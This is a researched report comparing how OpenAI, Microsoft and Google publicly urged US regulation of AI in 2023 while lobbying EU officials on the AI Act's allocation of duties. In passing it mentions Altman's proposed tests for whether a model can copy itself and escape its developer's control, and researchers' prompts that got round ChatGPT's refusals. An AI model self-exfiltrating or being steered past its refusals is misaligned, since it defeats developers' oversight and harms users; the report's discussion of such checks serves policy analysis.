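# AI Companies' Public Calls for Regulation and Their Private Lobbying

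## How does the EU AI Act assign duties, and how does lobbying on it come to light?

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. Five weeks later, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the European Union's AI Act in ways that would lighten the company's own duties (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). Microsoft and Google, whose leaders also called for regulation in the United States that year, had also lobbied in Brussels to weaken the Act.

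A firm's public position is what it says openly under its own name, for instance in testimony or a blog post. Private lobbying is the attempt to influence officials through meetings, unpublished papers or intermediaries, and outsiders find out about it late or not at all. For the EU AI Act, whether the two conflict depends largely on which company in a chain of companies has to carry out the law's duties.

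### Duties that follow from the use of a system

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels. The highest covers nine practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. At the next level, companies may sell high-risk systems only if the systems meet requirements on risk management, documentation and human oversight, among others. For chatbots and image generators, companies need only make clear to people that they are dealing with AI or its output. All other systems, such as spam filters, face no new obligations. The European Parliament's summary of the original proposal put the vast majority of AI systems in this last group.

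An AI system can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is through product safety rules, which cover, for example, AI in a surgical robot that has to pass an outside safety check. The second is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, policing, border control and employment. Software that sorts CVs for recruiters is on the list. The list is exhaustive, and the Commission can add to it only under set conditions.

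On both routes, the classification depends on the system's "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeat the legal definition, which is the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions, as the provider describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider must make this assessment before putting the system on the market. Promising that a human will review the results does not change the classification because, as the Commission explains in the part of the guidelines on Annex III, human involvement cannot change what a system is for.

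Boine and Rolnick (2023) show in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* that the idea comes from product safety law. A manufacturer knows what a pressure cooker is for, tests it for that purpose, and is responsible if it explodes in normal use. Boine and Rolnick argue that this approach suited the kind of AI European policymakers had in mind when they settled on it in a February 2020 White Paper. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that does one job in one setting: US courts used it to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found in 2016 that it was biased against Black defendants.

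In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, the large language model that preceded ChatGPT. It could summarise a contract, draft an advertisement or compare two job applicants, but OpenAI had not chosen any of these as its purpose. A law based on the provider's intended use has no basis for regulating such a system. The Commission still kept that approach when it proposed the Act in April 2021, and Mozilla (2022), the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, pointed out that the proposal did not cover "general-purpose AI systems", the term soon used for systems with many possible uses. Boine and Rolnick write that lawmakers saw the gap after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. That date is slightly too late, since OpenAI was already objecting to draft wording on general-purpose systems that September.

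### One CV tool and two ways to assign the duties

Suppose a recruitment firm builds a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants, using a language model rented from another company. Ranking job applicants is on the Act's Annex III list of high-risk uses, so someone has to carry the high-risk duties. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU proposes new artificial intelligence regulation* (2021) listed these duties when the law was proposed: a quality management system, technical documentation, logs, a conformity assessment (a check against the law's requirements before sale), registration, and corrective action when something goes wrong. The final Act keeps all of them, but lawmakers had to decide which company should be responsible for them.

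| | Duties on the model's maker | Duties on the recruitment firm |
|---|---|---|
| Who documents? | The maker, for every high-risk use that its customers might build | The firm, for its own tool, with facts about the model that it has to get from the maker |
| Who tests? | The maker, without knowing the jobs or the applicants | The firm, on real applications, without access to the model's training |
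| Who answers to the authorities if the tool ranks women lower? | The maker, which may have to change the model for all its customers | The firm, which has to repair or withdraw its tool while the maker goes on selling the model |

The European Commission's examples for recruiters illustrate the case for placing the duties on the firm that applies AI to a particular use. A tool that scores applicants and produces a "top five" is high-risk, even if the recruiter can overrule it. A tool that only arranges incoming CVs in a searchable database is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that helps applicants improve their own CVs falls outside the high-risk category. The same language model could run all three, and its maker might never learn which one a customer had built. Google and Microsoft argued similarly that, in Perrigo's summary, the heaviest burden belongs with companies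 that deliberately apply AI to a high-risk use.

However, the firm may be unable to do what the law requires. CEPS (2022), a Brussels think tank, warned that companies which reach a general-purpose model only through a programming interface would end up selling systems "that they cannot fully observe, let alone control". If the model learned from its training data to mark down CVs with gaps for childcare, the recruitment firm could perhaps detect the pattern and filter the results, but only the maker could retrain the model, and that repair would reach every tool built on it. The makers are also often the larger companies, so a rule that spares them tends to shift the cost to smaller ones. CEPS still recommended "soft commitments" for the makers rather than the full set of high-risk duties, and wanted the Act to discourage this kind of access for high-risk uses.

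The Act currently puts the main burden on the recruitment firm and obliges the model's maker to help. It distinguishes between a provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer, which uses the system in its own work. The recruitment firm is the provider of the CV tool, and an employer that buys the tool is a deployer. Deployers have fewer duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system. A recruitment firm that builds the tool and also uses it is both provider and deployer. The model's maker must agree in writing with the firm on what information and technical access the firm will get.

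The recruitment firm might instead use an existing general-purpose chatbot for screening. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this change of purpose makes the chatbot a high-risk system and the firm its provider, in place of the chatbot's supplier. Article 25 still requires the supplier to hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

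It is therefore unsettled how much a supplier can gain from a sentence in its terms of service. The Commission's guidelines, which are not binding and were issued in May 2026 as a draft for consultation, treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as fit for almost any use and does not consistently rule out high-risk ones. A disclaimer is not enough if the provider's advertising or examples promote such uses. MLex's *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* raises the harder question of whether all of ChatGPT would be high-risk, or only the service some clients receive, if OpenAI banned CV screening for everyone except a few valuable clients.

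Besides its rules on AI systems, the final Act has a chapter on the general-purpose AI models underneath them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the Act regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The chapter on models has applied since August 2025. An amending law of 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for uses on the Annex III list until 2 December 2027, so no recruitment firm has yet had to meet them.

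### Who writes an EU law

Three institutions take part in making EU law, and a lobbyist can approach each of them. The Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* sets out the steps, which took a little over three years for the AI Act.

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the law and proposes it. It did so in April 2021.
2. The Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the member states, works out its position. National experts go through the technical points and ambassadors take the political ones. The Council had its version of the AI Act in December 2022.
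3. The European Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect, prepares its own version in committees and then votes on it. That vote came on 14 June 2023.
4. Negotiators for the Council and the Parliament look for a compromise, with the Commission at the table. These informal meetings are called trilogues.
5. The Council and the Parliament each formally approve the compromise. Both have to adopt an identical text, as Del Monte (2021), in *Understanding trilogue*, explains, or there is no law. The final AI Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

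The order of the legislative stages matters for any claim that a company changed the Act. OpenAI sent its unpublished paper to Commission and Council officials in September 2022, while the Council was still working on its version. In June 2023, Perrigo wrote that several of OpenAI's proposals had reached the "final text", but that text was the Parliament's position going into the trilogues, and the law was not final for another year.

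Trilogues are also the hardest stage for outsiders to follow. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* argues that their secrecy favours lobbyists with money and connections. The Observatory campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels and was petitioning for open trilogues at the time, so it was not a neutral source, but negotiators do meet behind closed doors.

### How outsiders learn of lobbying

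Much of the interest in this lobbying comes from a fear of regulatory capture, where regulation serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. When a company wins an amendment, that is not necessarily capture, because the amendment may also have improved the law.

Most of what is known about OpenAI's early lobbying in Brussels comes from freedom-of-information requests. EU law lets citizens and residents request documents from the institutions, including letters from companies and officials' notes of meetings. Officials may withhold or black out passages to protect commercial secrets or an unfinished decision. Time used this right to obtain documents about the Commission's dealings with OpenAI, including official records of meetings in June 2022 and March 2023. It also published OpenAI's seven-page paper of September 2022 in full, nine months after the paper was written and six days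 after the Parliament voted on the Act.

Some of these documents are stronger evidence than others. The paper is in OpenAI's own words, so it is good evidence of what the company wanted. The claim that OpenAI worried general-purpose systems would count as high-risk comes from an official's summary of what three visitors said at the June 2022 meeting. Perrigo also cites an unnamed Commission source, who recalled that the visitors never explained what good regulation would look like. That may well be right, but nobody who wasn't at the meeting can check it.

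Meeting logs are quicker to obtain but much less detailed. The Commission publishes the date, the participants and a line on the subject. In 2022 it did this only for commissioners, their close advisers and the heads of its departments, so a meeting with lower-ranking officials became public only if somebody requested the records. In the EU Transparency Register, a public database, organisations that try to influence EU policy report their own estimates of their annual lobbying spending and list the laws they track.

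In the United States, companies that employ lobbyists must report to Congress every quarter. The reports list the amount spent, the bills and issues the lobbyists worked on, and the chambers or agencies they contacted, but companies do not have to state whether they supported or opposed a bill. The US Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, so a paper that a company gives to a senator's staff may never become public. US records therefore reveal more about spending than about what companies asked for, while the documents from Brussels contain actual requests for changes to the law.

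The remaining channel is leaks from officials, employees or rivals. These are the least predictable, and leakers usually choose which documents to release.

Lobbying can be private to different degrees. When the Commission consults on a planned law, it posts the replies on its website, so a company's reply is a public position even if few people read it. A logged meeting is partly private, since outsiders know little more than that it took place. A paper like OpenAI's stays private until someone requests or leaks it. Lobbying through others is the least visible, because even the official who hears the argument may not know who paid for it. Corporate Europe Observatory accuses the technology companies of using "covert groups" and experts whom they fund.

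Lobbying in private is not in itself a sign of bad faith. OpenAI told Time that European policymakers had asked for its paper, and officials who draft technical rules routinely ask companies for such comments. A company may also have made the same request both in private and in an open consultation. If its leaders were saying something else in Washington, critics could then still accuse it of inconsistency, but hardly of concealment.

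## What did OpenAI, Microsoft and Google tell US lawmakers in 2023?

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft asked the US Senate for licensing, which would require developers to get government permission before building or releasing certain AI models. Altman made the request on 16 May and Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, on 12 September, both under oath before the same subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Google also said it welcomed regulation, but it opposed a new AI agency and made its case in a filing, policy papers and a closed meeting rather than in testimony. Laura Sheridan, the company's head of patent policy, appears to have been the only Google witness to address Congress on AI that year, and she spoke about patents on 7 June.

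### OpenAI: a licence for future models

Altman gave the Senate prepared testimony, answered questions at the hearing, and sent further written answers five weeks later. He asked for a different amount of regulation each time.

In the prepared text, Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, called regulation of AI "essential" and made three proposals:

1. The government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Companies would test these models before release, use outside testers as well as their own, and publish the results.
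2. The safety standards should be flexible. A broad range of experts and organisations would write them and update them regularly as the technology changed.
3. Governments should cooperate on AI safety, work out how to apply licensing worldwide, and look at possible forms of intergovernmental oversight.

Altman's first proposal left open whether companies would have to register their models or get licences for them. The difference is large, because a company that registers a model can carry on once it has informed the government, while one that needs a licence has to wait for permission. His text did not propose an agency to run either scheme.

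Altman went further in his spoken testimony, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Senator Lindsey Graham asked him whether the tools OpenAI was creating should need a licence. Altman said yes and added, "We've been calling for this." Graham then suggested an agency that could issue and revoke licences, and Altman agreed that it should clearly have that power. When Senator John Kennedy later asked each witness for two or three specific reforms, Altman put such an agency first. He also wanted tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

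In his written answers of 22 June, *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" and pointed out that governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. He again left out the agency, and he did not mention the power to withdraw a licence. The strongest version of OpenAI's position therefore rests on Altman's oral testimony, given partly at a senator's prompting. That testimony counts because it was sworn and public, but OpenAI did not include this version in either of the documents it prepared for the Senate.

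Altman was clearer about when licensing should start. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover so much, and Altman told her he did not want one for "what these models are capable of today". He wanted it for later systems, as developers got closer to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). The written answers likewise refer to "future generations" of the most capable foundation models (large models trained on broad data). OpenAI could therefore have kept selling GPT-4, released two months before the hearing, without a licence.

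Senator Jon Ossoff asked what the threshold for requiring a licence should be. Altman replied that the easiest approach would be to require one for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, although he thought it would be harder to design. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he named a model that can manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs and a model that could help create new biological agents. The first example might have applied to GPT-4 itself, since Altman had said earlier in the hearing that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns. He was speaking off the cuff and had offered to send Ossoff's office a more considered list. Five weeks later he still counted the definition of the licensed models among the "many open questions".

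He also said that start-ups, independent researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and alter, should face lighter requirements. "The regulatory pressure should be on us," he told Senator Peter Welch, and on Google and the few other leading companies. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who testified beside him, agreed but warned of regulatory capture, in which the burden of compliance could keep out small companies while little else changed.

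Altman rejected an immediate six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which thousands of people, including Marcus, had called for in an open letter. He said that audits and safety standards mattered more than waiting for a fixed period. A pause would have had little effect on OpenAI, at least by his account, because the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months.

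Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent for international oversight. He thought the United States could lead because of its power over the companies that supply advanced chips. On 22 May, six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever developed the idea in a post on OpenAI's website. They proposed an international authority that could inspect the most advanced AI projects, require audits and restrict the release of systems. This plan was also for future "superintelligence", meaning systems far more capable than any that existed, and they wanted models below a high threshold to be exempt from licences and audits.

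Altman came closest to addressing the Brussels dispute in his written answer to Senator Richard Durbin, who had asked who should be liable for harm. Altman said that AI services, the companies that build on them and the users should share responsibility according to what each controls. A court might consider, for example, whether the developer had clearly stated which uses it allowed and whether the user had ignored those rules. In the case of the CV tool, if OpenAI's terms prohibited screening job applicants, more of the blame would fall on the recruitment firm. Altman added that existing laws already covered many of the most consequential uses, including in health, finance and education.

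Altman next testified in Congress in May 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow down American AI.

### Microsoft: licences for models and data centres

Smith had set out his position before he testified. Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* on 25 May 2023. The next day, Communications Daily's *Microsoft President Smith Wants AI Regulator* (2023) reported that he had also asked for an executive order requiring federal agencies to buy AI services only from organisations that followed approved safety frameworks.

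By September, the companies had a specific proposal to support. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, had just released a framework for an AI law. According to GeekWire, it would require companies developing AI for "high risk" applications to register and obtain a licence, and an independent body would oversee them. ("High risk" was the senators' phrase and did not refer to the EU's list of uses.) Blumenthal told the hearing that the framework would also require companies to be open about the limits of their models and make them liable for harms such as privacy breaches.

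In his prepared text, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) wrote that Microsoft supported the licensing regime and the oversight body. Microsoft had signed the White House's voluntary safety commitments in July, but he argued that the risks of the most capable models were too important to leave to self-regulation. He divided AI technology into three layers and proposed different duties for each.

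| Layer | Example | What Smith proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | A bank's tool for assessing loans | Enforce existing laws, such as those against discrimination, and label AI-generated images and video where they could deceive people |
| Models | A successor to GPT-4 | License the developer, require tests before release, and possibly require advance notice of large training runs |
| Data centres | The Microsoft cloud that runs such a model | License the operator, set security requirements, and make the operator check who its customers are |

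The proposal in the last row would have heavily affected Microsoft's own business, because Microsoft is one of the largest cloud providers and supplied the computing that OpenAI used. The proposal in the first row was less demanding. Smith wrote that a bank using AI to judge mortgage applicants is not allowed to discriminate by race or gender, and that "we just need to apply the laws we already have". At the hearing he went further and said that certain applications with the highest risks should need a licence too.

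Smith also wanted developers and deployers to have separate duties, as in his proposal for "safety brakes", which the law would require for AI that controls critical infrastructure such as a power grid. He compared them to the brake that catches a lift if its cable snaps. The regulator would first decide which systems needed a brake. The developer would have to build in a way to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off, and the deployer would have to test it regularly and prove that its staff could use it. The system could run only in a licensed data centre, so that the centre's operator could intervene if the first brake failed. Smith acknowledged that few AI systems controlled infrastructure in this way in 2023, so the requirement would have placed little burden on Microsoft at first.

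In the hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), held in September, Ossoff asked Smith what a company would need a licence to do. Smith answered that it should mostly be a licence to deploy a model. He compared a model to a new Boeing aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration has to certify as safe before an airline can fly it. He said a developer might have to tell the authority when it started and finished training a model, but would not usually need permission to train. Altman had wanted licensing to cover development as well as release.

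Like Altman, Smith left much undecided. He called a licensing regime "indispensable" in some high-risk cases but did not think one agency could deal with every problem. He thought the Food and Drug Administration, for instance, should keep approving drugs and learn to assess AI for itself. He told Ossoff that it was hard to decide who should need a licence, and that the process should not be so difficult that only a few big companies could get through it.

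Microsoft allowed children from the age of 13 to use its Bing chatbot, and Hawley asked Smith to commit on the spot to a higher age limit and reliable age checks. Smith said only that he was happy to discuss the right age further. He argued that a 14-year-old could benefit from an AI tutor in algebra, and said that he was not asking for trust: "That's why you have a licensing obligation." Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed yet. In its later written answers, Microsoft (2023) defended the limit of 13, citing the benefits for teenagers and its safeguards. An age limit is a much smaller matter than a licence, but Microsoft could have raised it without waiting for Congress, whereas licensing required a law.

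### What the senators heard about the EU Act

Altman never mentioned the EU's AI Act at the May hearing, though others raised it several times. Blumenthal noted that the European Parliament was already working on it. Senator Chris Coons asked Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, whether the EU was heading in the right direction, and she said that its approach "makes a ton of sense". IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and she saw the same idea in the Act. She also opposed creating a new agency, which OpenAI supported.

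No senator asked Altman directly for his view of the Act. His written answers are dated 22 June, two days after Time published OpenAI's lobbying paper, but the questions were not about Europe. In those answers, he mentioned the EU only once, when he supported the US-EU Trade and Technology Council's efforts to align AI rules. The council is a forum where the two governments coordinate policy.

Smith's prepared text and Microsoft's written answers do not mention the Act either. The prepared text mentions Brussels only in an example of how common aviation standards let aircraft cross borders, in this case on a flight from Brussels to New York. Smith hoped for a similar arrangement for AI, in which a system that one country had judged safe would qualify as safe in another.

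Nobody asked OpenAI what it had requested from EU lawmakers working on the AI Act, the most comprehensive AI law then in preparation, and the company did not bring it up. This was not a false statement, but it meant that senators considered OpenAI's call for licensing without knowing about those requests.

### Google: regulation without a new agency

Google set out its position most fully in a June 2023 filing to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency that had asked for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. Google preferred that existing regulators supervise AI in the sectors they already knew, such as finance and health care, rather than a new "Department of AI". A central body like the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards and does not license products, would advise those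 regulators.

Google's argument resembles IBM's. A mistake by a medical AI tool can injure a patient, while a mistake by a tool that drafts advertisements is usually harmless, and a health regulator is better placed than a general AI agency to judge the medical tool. But the same model may underlie both tools. Sector regulators mostly deal with companies that sell or use a finished product, so Google's plan offered no obvious authority to examine the model before anyone built on it. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted licensing for that stage, at least for the most capable models.

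Google's overall message in 2023 was friendlier to regulation than the filing alone might suggest. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in the Financial Times in May that AI was too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well. In a policy paper that month, Google also accepted a role for government, but called for rules proportionate to the risk of each use and warned against holding back innovation.

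Pichai then took part in the first AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting for senators that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held on 13 September. Schumer said afterwards that he had asked the guests whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and that all of them had raised their hands. This is weak evidence of what any of them wanted, because supporters of licensing and people who thought existing regulators were enough could both have said yes. Smith was also due to attend the forum. The day before it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Hawley had thanked him for answering questions in public while other industry leaders prepared for the private meeting.

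### How much each position would have bound the company

At the end of the May hearing, Blumenthal recalled the many industries that tell Congress they are "all in favor of rules, but not those rules". He thought the witnesses were sincere. Sincerity is hard to check, but readers can compare what each company would have had to do if Congress had adopted its 2023 position.

Microsoft's proposals would have placed the most requirements on the company itself. It would have needed a licence to release its next highly capable model and another for the data centres that ran such models. It would also have had to check its cloud customers and build safety brakes into any system it made for critical infrastructure. Under OpenAI's proposals, OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 as before and would have needed a licence only for a more powerful successor. Google's proposals would not have required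 it to get a licence. Regulators in each sector would have overseen its products, as many already had the authority to do.

Microsoft ranks ahead of OpenAI because Smith backed, in writing, a framework that two senators meant to turn into law, whereas Altman proposed an agency with the power to revoke licences only in his spoken answers. The order is open to dispute, because Altman also wanted licensing to begin at the development stage, and losing its licence could have shut down OpenAI's main business, while Microsoft would still have had Windows and Office to sell. Neither man said how capable a model would have to be before it needed a licence. With a high enough threshold, both companies could have gone for years without applying for one.

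## What did the three firms ask European officials for?

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all asked European officials to place the AI Act's heaviest duties on companies that apply a model to a high-risk use, rather than on the company that built it. They disagreed about what the builder should still have to do. In 2022, OpenAI asked for a conditional exemption, while Google said that makers of general-purpose systems could hardly meet the high-risk rules in practice. In October 2023, Microsoft wanted rules for only the most capable models, while Google wanted negotiators to drop the separate rules planned for those models.

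The companies were reacting to drafts that kept changing. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose systems. According to Council minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, the Commission at first saw no need even to define them, "as only high-risk use is regulated". France, which chaired the Council in early 2022, then proposed duties for the makers of these systems, including some of the high-risk requirements. Some governments welcomed this, and others wanted to keep such systems out of the Act. Companies that opposed the French text were therefore defending the Commission's original design, and some governments agreed with them.

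### OpenAI's first meetings with the Commission

At the June 2022 meeting in Brussels, OpenAI's three employees worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk, according to the official note that Time obtained. In further passages quoted by Perrigo, OpenAI wanted the Commission to "clarify the risk framework", asked how it could help, and feared that more systems would become high-risk "by default". The Commission's file name for the note dates the meeting to 16 June, one day after the date on the French text, which made the worry topical.

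The note records a concern but no request for particular wording. Perrigo's unnamed Commission source recalled that officials understood OpenAI to be afraid of "overregulation" that could hold back innovation. The source said the visitors described their safety measures but did not explicitly argue that these entitled OpenAI to lighter rules.

OpenAI had been in contact with the Commission before this meeting, which Perrigo calls the company's first with the Commission in Brussels. On 4 May 2023, in *Exchanges with OpenAI*, Margarida da Silva asked the Commission's digital department for all its records of meetings and correspondence with the company. The files she eventually received include a note of a meeting on 13 April 2022. The department should have answered within 15 working days, or 30 with an extension, but she was still waiting on 10 November 2023, when the final negotiations on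 the Act were well advanced.

### The exemption OpenAI wanted for general-purpose systems

In its September 2022 *White Paper on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*, OpenAI praised the EU for attempting a comprehensive law and said it expected the Act to be "a key mechanism" for making AI tools safe. It then proposed changes to the drafts, usually with replacement wording.

The most important request concerned an opt-out in the French text. Under the draft Article 4c, the maker of a general-purpose system escaped the new duties if its instructions explicitly excluded all high-risk uses. But another paragraph removed the opt-out if the maker had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI believed it qualified for the opt-out because it already banned most of the uses the Act treated as high-risk. For example, it did not let customers use GPT-3 to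 decide who was eligible for a job, though it might let them use it to draft job adverts that a person then checked. But OpenAI also studied how people might misuse GPT-3, and it could lose the opt-out if those studies counted as "sufficient reasons".

OpenAI's argument was about incentives. If a company loses its exemption by learning about misuse, it does better not to look, and OpenAI warned the EU against encouraging providers to "turn a blind eye to potential risks". It asked lawmakers to delete the paragraph on misuse and to exempt any provider that did three things:

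1. It explicitly excluded high-risk uses in its instructions.
2. It periodically assessed how people might misuse the system.
3. It took "reasonable mitigation measures" against those risks.

Suppose a recruitment firm builds its CV-ranking tool on GPT-3 in breach of OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI has good reason to expect this. OpenAI could lose its exemption under the French text and have to meet some of the high-risk requirements for GPT-3 as a whole. OpenAI's own wording would let it keep the exemption as long as it had taken reasonable measures, such as reviewing new customers and blocking those who broke the rules.

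The point about incentives is sound, since the French text did penalise companies for finding out about misuse. But OpenAI's wording did not specify who would judge whether its measures were reasonable or require a provider to show its assessments to anyone. OpenAI's changes also would not have solved a different problem with the opt-out, raised in a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. Once a provider had excluded high-risk uses, it was unclear what a business or private user would have to do if they used the system for one anyway.

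OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself", but it also said it understood the worries about companies releasing general-purpose systems without any regulation. It did not ask the EU to leave these systems out of the Act.

### OpenAI's requests on generated text, safety updates and high-risk uses

OpenAI also wanted lawmakers to delete an amendment that two committees of the Parliament had drafted in April 2022. The amendment would have made a system high-risk under Annex III if people could mistake its text for authentic human writing, or if it made convincing recordings or videos that misrepresented real people.

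OpenAI argued that Article 52 of the draft already required companies to disclose AI-generated content. It feared that GPT-3 and its image generator DALL-E would be classed as high-risk merely because they could in theory produce the content described. It pointed out that its own rules forbade customers to mislead people about whether they were dealing with AI. It recommended that lawmakers rely on Article 52, amending it if necessary, and suggested that providers might watermark their content or keep a way to confirm that their system had made it.

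This change might have helped OpenAI more than the wider exemption. The amendment applied to what a system produced, whatever the customer's purpose, so banning risky uses would not have avoided it. OpenAI's fear was well founded for GPT-3, since language models are mainly used to write text that reads as if a person wrote it. It was less convincing for DALL-E, which made still images, because the wording OpenAI quoted covers text, audio and video. OpenAI also did not allow users to generate images of specific individuals.

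The draft required a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification", meaning a change that affected a high-risk system's compliance or its intended purpose. OpenAI's practice was to release a system with tight restrictions, watch how people used it and adjust it often. It argued that the rule could delay safety fixes, such as an urgent response to new forms of hate speech. It proposed exempting changes made for safety if the company did not reasonably expect them to harm anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the company later had reason to think a change might do harm, it would have to withdraw the change and carry out a new assessment before reintroducing it.

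This would have saved providers time and money, but it would also have let them decide which changes were safe. That can be hard to judge. For example, a stricter hate speech filter may also block messages in which people describe abuse they have suffered. Perrigo writes that EU officials would carry out the assessment, but under the Commission's proposal, providers of most Annex III systems would have done it themselves. OpenAI had less to gain than other companies because, as it acknowledged in a footnote, it makes general-purpose systems and might not need such assessments unless it or its customers built a high-risk application.

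OpenAI's remaining proposals would have narrowed two entries in Annex III. The recruitment entry covered software for "advertising vacancies" as well as for screening and evaluating candidates, so it might have applied to an OpenAI customer that used GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions. The education entry covered "assessing students", which might have included a tool that helped teachers write exam questions. OpenAI argued that a person reviewed the text in both cases, and that these uses posed little risk to anyone's job or education. The change would have spared the companies that built such tools the full set of high-risk duties and protected a market for GPT-3.

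These examples are reasonable, but OpenAI's replacement wording went further than they required. In its explanation, OpenAI agreed that a system should be high-risk if an employer relied on it "as a primary input" for a hiring decision. But its proposed text covered only systems intended to "make decision" about a person's suitability for a job, including by screening applications. That would clearly have included a tool that automatically rejected applicants, but it might not have included one that gave a recruiter a ranked list, because the recruiter would still make the decision. OpenAI may just have drafted the sentence loosely. Still, the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines treat a tool that ranks applicants as high-risk even if a person reviews the list.

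OpenAI wanted the EU to be able to make the law stricter by adding new high-risk uses to Annex III quickly as AI improved. It also welcomed a proposal from the Czech Republic, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2022, to let the Commission remove uses from the list.

### OpenAI in the spring of 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Parliament began to consider stricter rules. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (November 2023), the Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed in March 2023 classifying systems able to write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. The proposal would have covered ChatGPT.

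On 31 March OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to Commission officials. According to the official note that Time obtained, an OpenAI employee told them that "learning by operating" was "of great importance", by which the company meant releasing a model and adjusting it as people used it. OpenAI also said it could instruct the model to refuse to explain how to make dangerous substances. Perrigo points out that researchers had found prompts that got round such refusals. His account of the note mentions no request to change the law, but the argument supported OpenAI's case against high-risk status, which would have required a full assessment before release.

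The Commission has released more than one record of OpenAI's meetings that day. Da Silva received a note of a meeting with Roberto Viola, the head of the digital department. Vranken (2023), in *Meetings on the AI Act*, obtained minutes of a meeting with the staff of Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner who had presented the AI Act with Thierry Breton. Bram Vranken, who works for Corporate Europe Observatory, had to ask twice because the Commission first sent him papers about a later meeting with Vestager's staff, on 31 May. Henning (2023), in *Documents related to 31.05.2023 meeting with OpenAI*, separately requested and received the records of that later meeting.

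Citizens cannot use freedom-of-information requests to learn what lobbyists tell individual members of the Parliament, so the only accounts of those meetings are the politicians' own. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, told Corporate Europe Observatory that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT to her, assured her that the company was doing all it could to make AI safe, and asked for "flexibility". She did not say what that flexibility would have meant for the text of the Act.

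Altman was blunter in public. In May 2023, during a tour that included meetings with heads of government, he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act. He said OpenAI would try to comply but could "cease operating" in Europe if it was unable to. By 26 May he had taken this back and said the company had no plans to leave.

Corporate Europe Observatory calls Altman's remark a threat. The remark was conditional, and a company that cannot meet a country's rules does have to stop selling there. But he made it while the Parliament was finishing its text, about three weeks before the vote, so European politicians had reason to hear it as pressure. Unlike the white paper, the remark was public from the start, a month before Time reported OpenAI's written requests.

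### What Microsoft and Google asked for before ChatGPT

Microsoft contacted the Commission within days of the original proposal. In an email of 26 April 2021, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Commission, the company asked for a meeting about "the right balance on the regulatory front". It also asked where the Act would leave Europe between the United States and China, "where AI is less regulated". The email did not propose amendments.

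On 9 July 2021 Microsoft's lobbyists talked to Viola. The minutes record a discussion of the European and American positions on the draft, "including the possible impact on start-ups and SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises). Corporate Europe Observatory infers that Microsoft argued the Act would hurt small companies. This is plausible, but the minutes do not record who raised the subject or what Microsoft said about it.

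General-purpose systems first appeared in a Council draft in November 2021. Google publicly objected to the plans for them in April 2022, when Marian Croak, a Google vice president who led its work on responsible AI, spoke at a conference organised by the news outlet Politico. Google sponsored the session, and two of the Parliament's negotiators on the Act, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, took part. Croak said that the balance of responsibility between users, deployers and providers "needs to be better distinguished". Corporate Europe Observatory interprets this to mean that only companies that adapt a model for a specific task should have to comply. Croak's quoted words are vaguer, but the interpretation fits what Google told the Commission in writing that summer.

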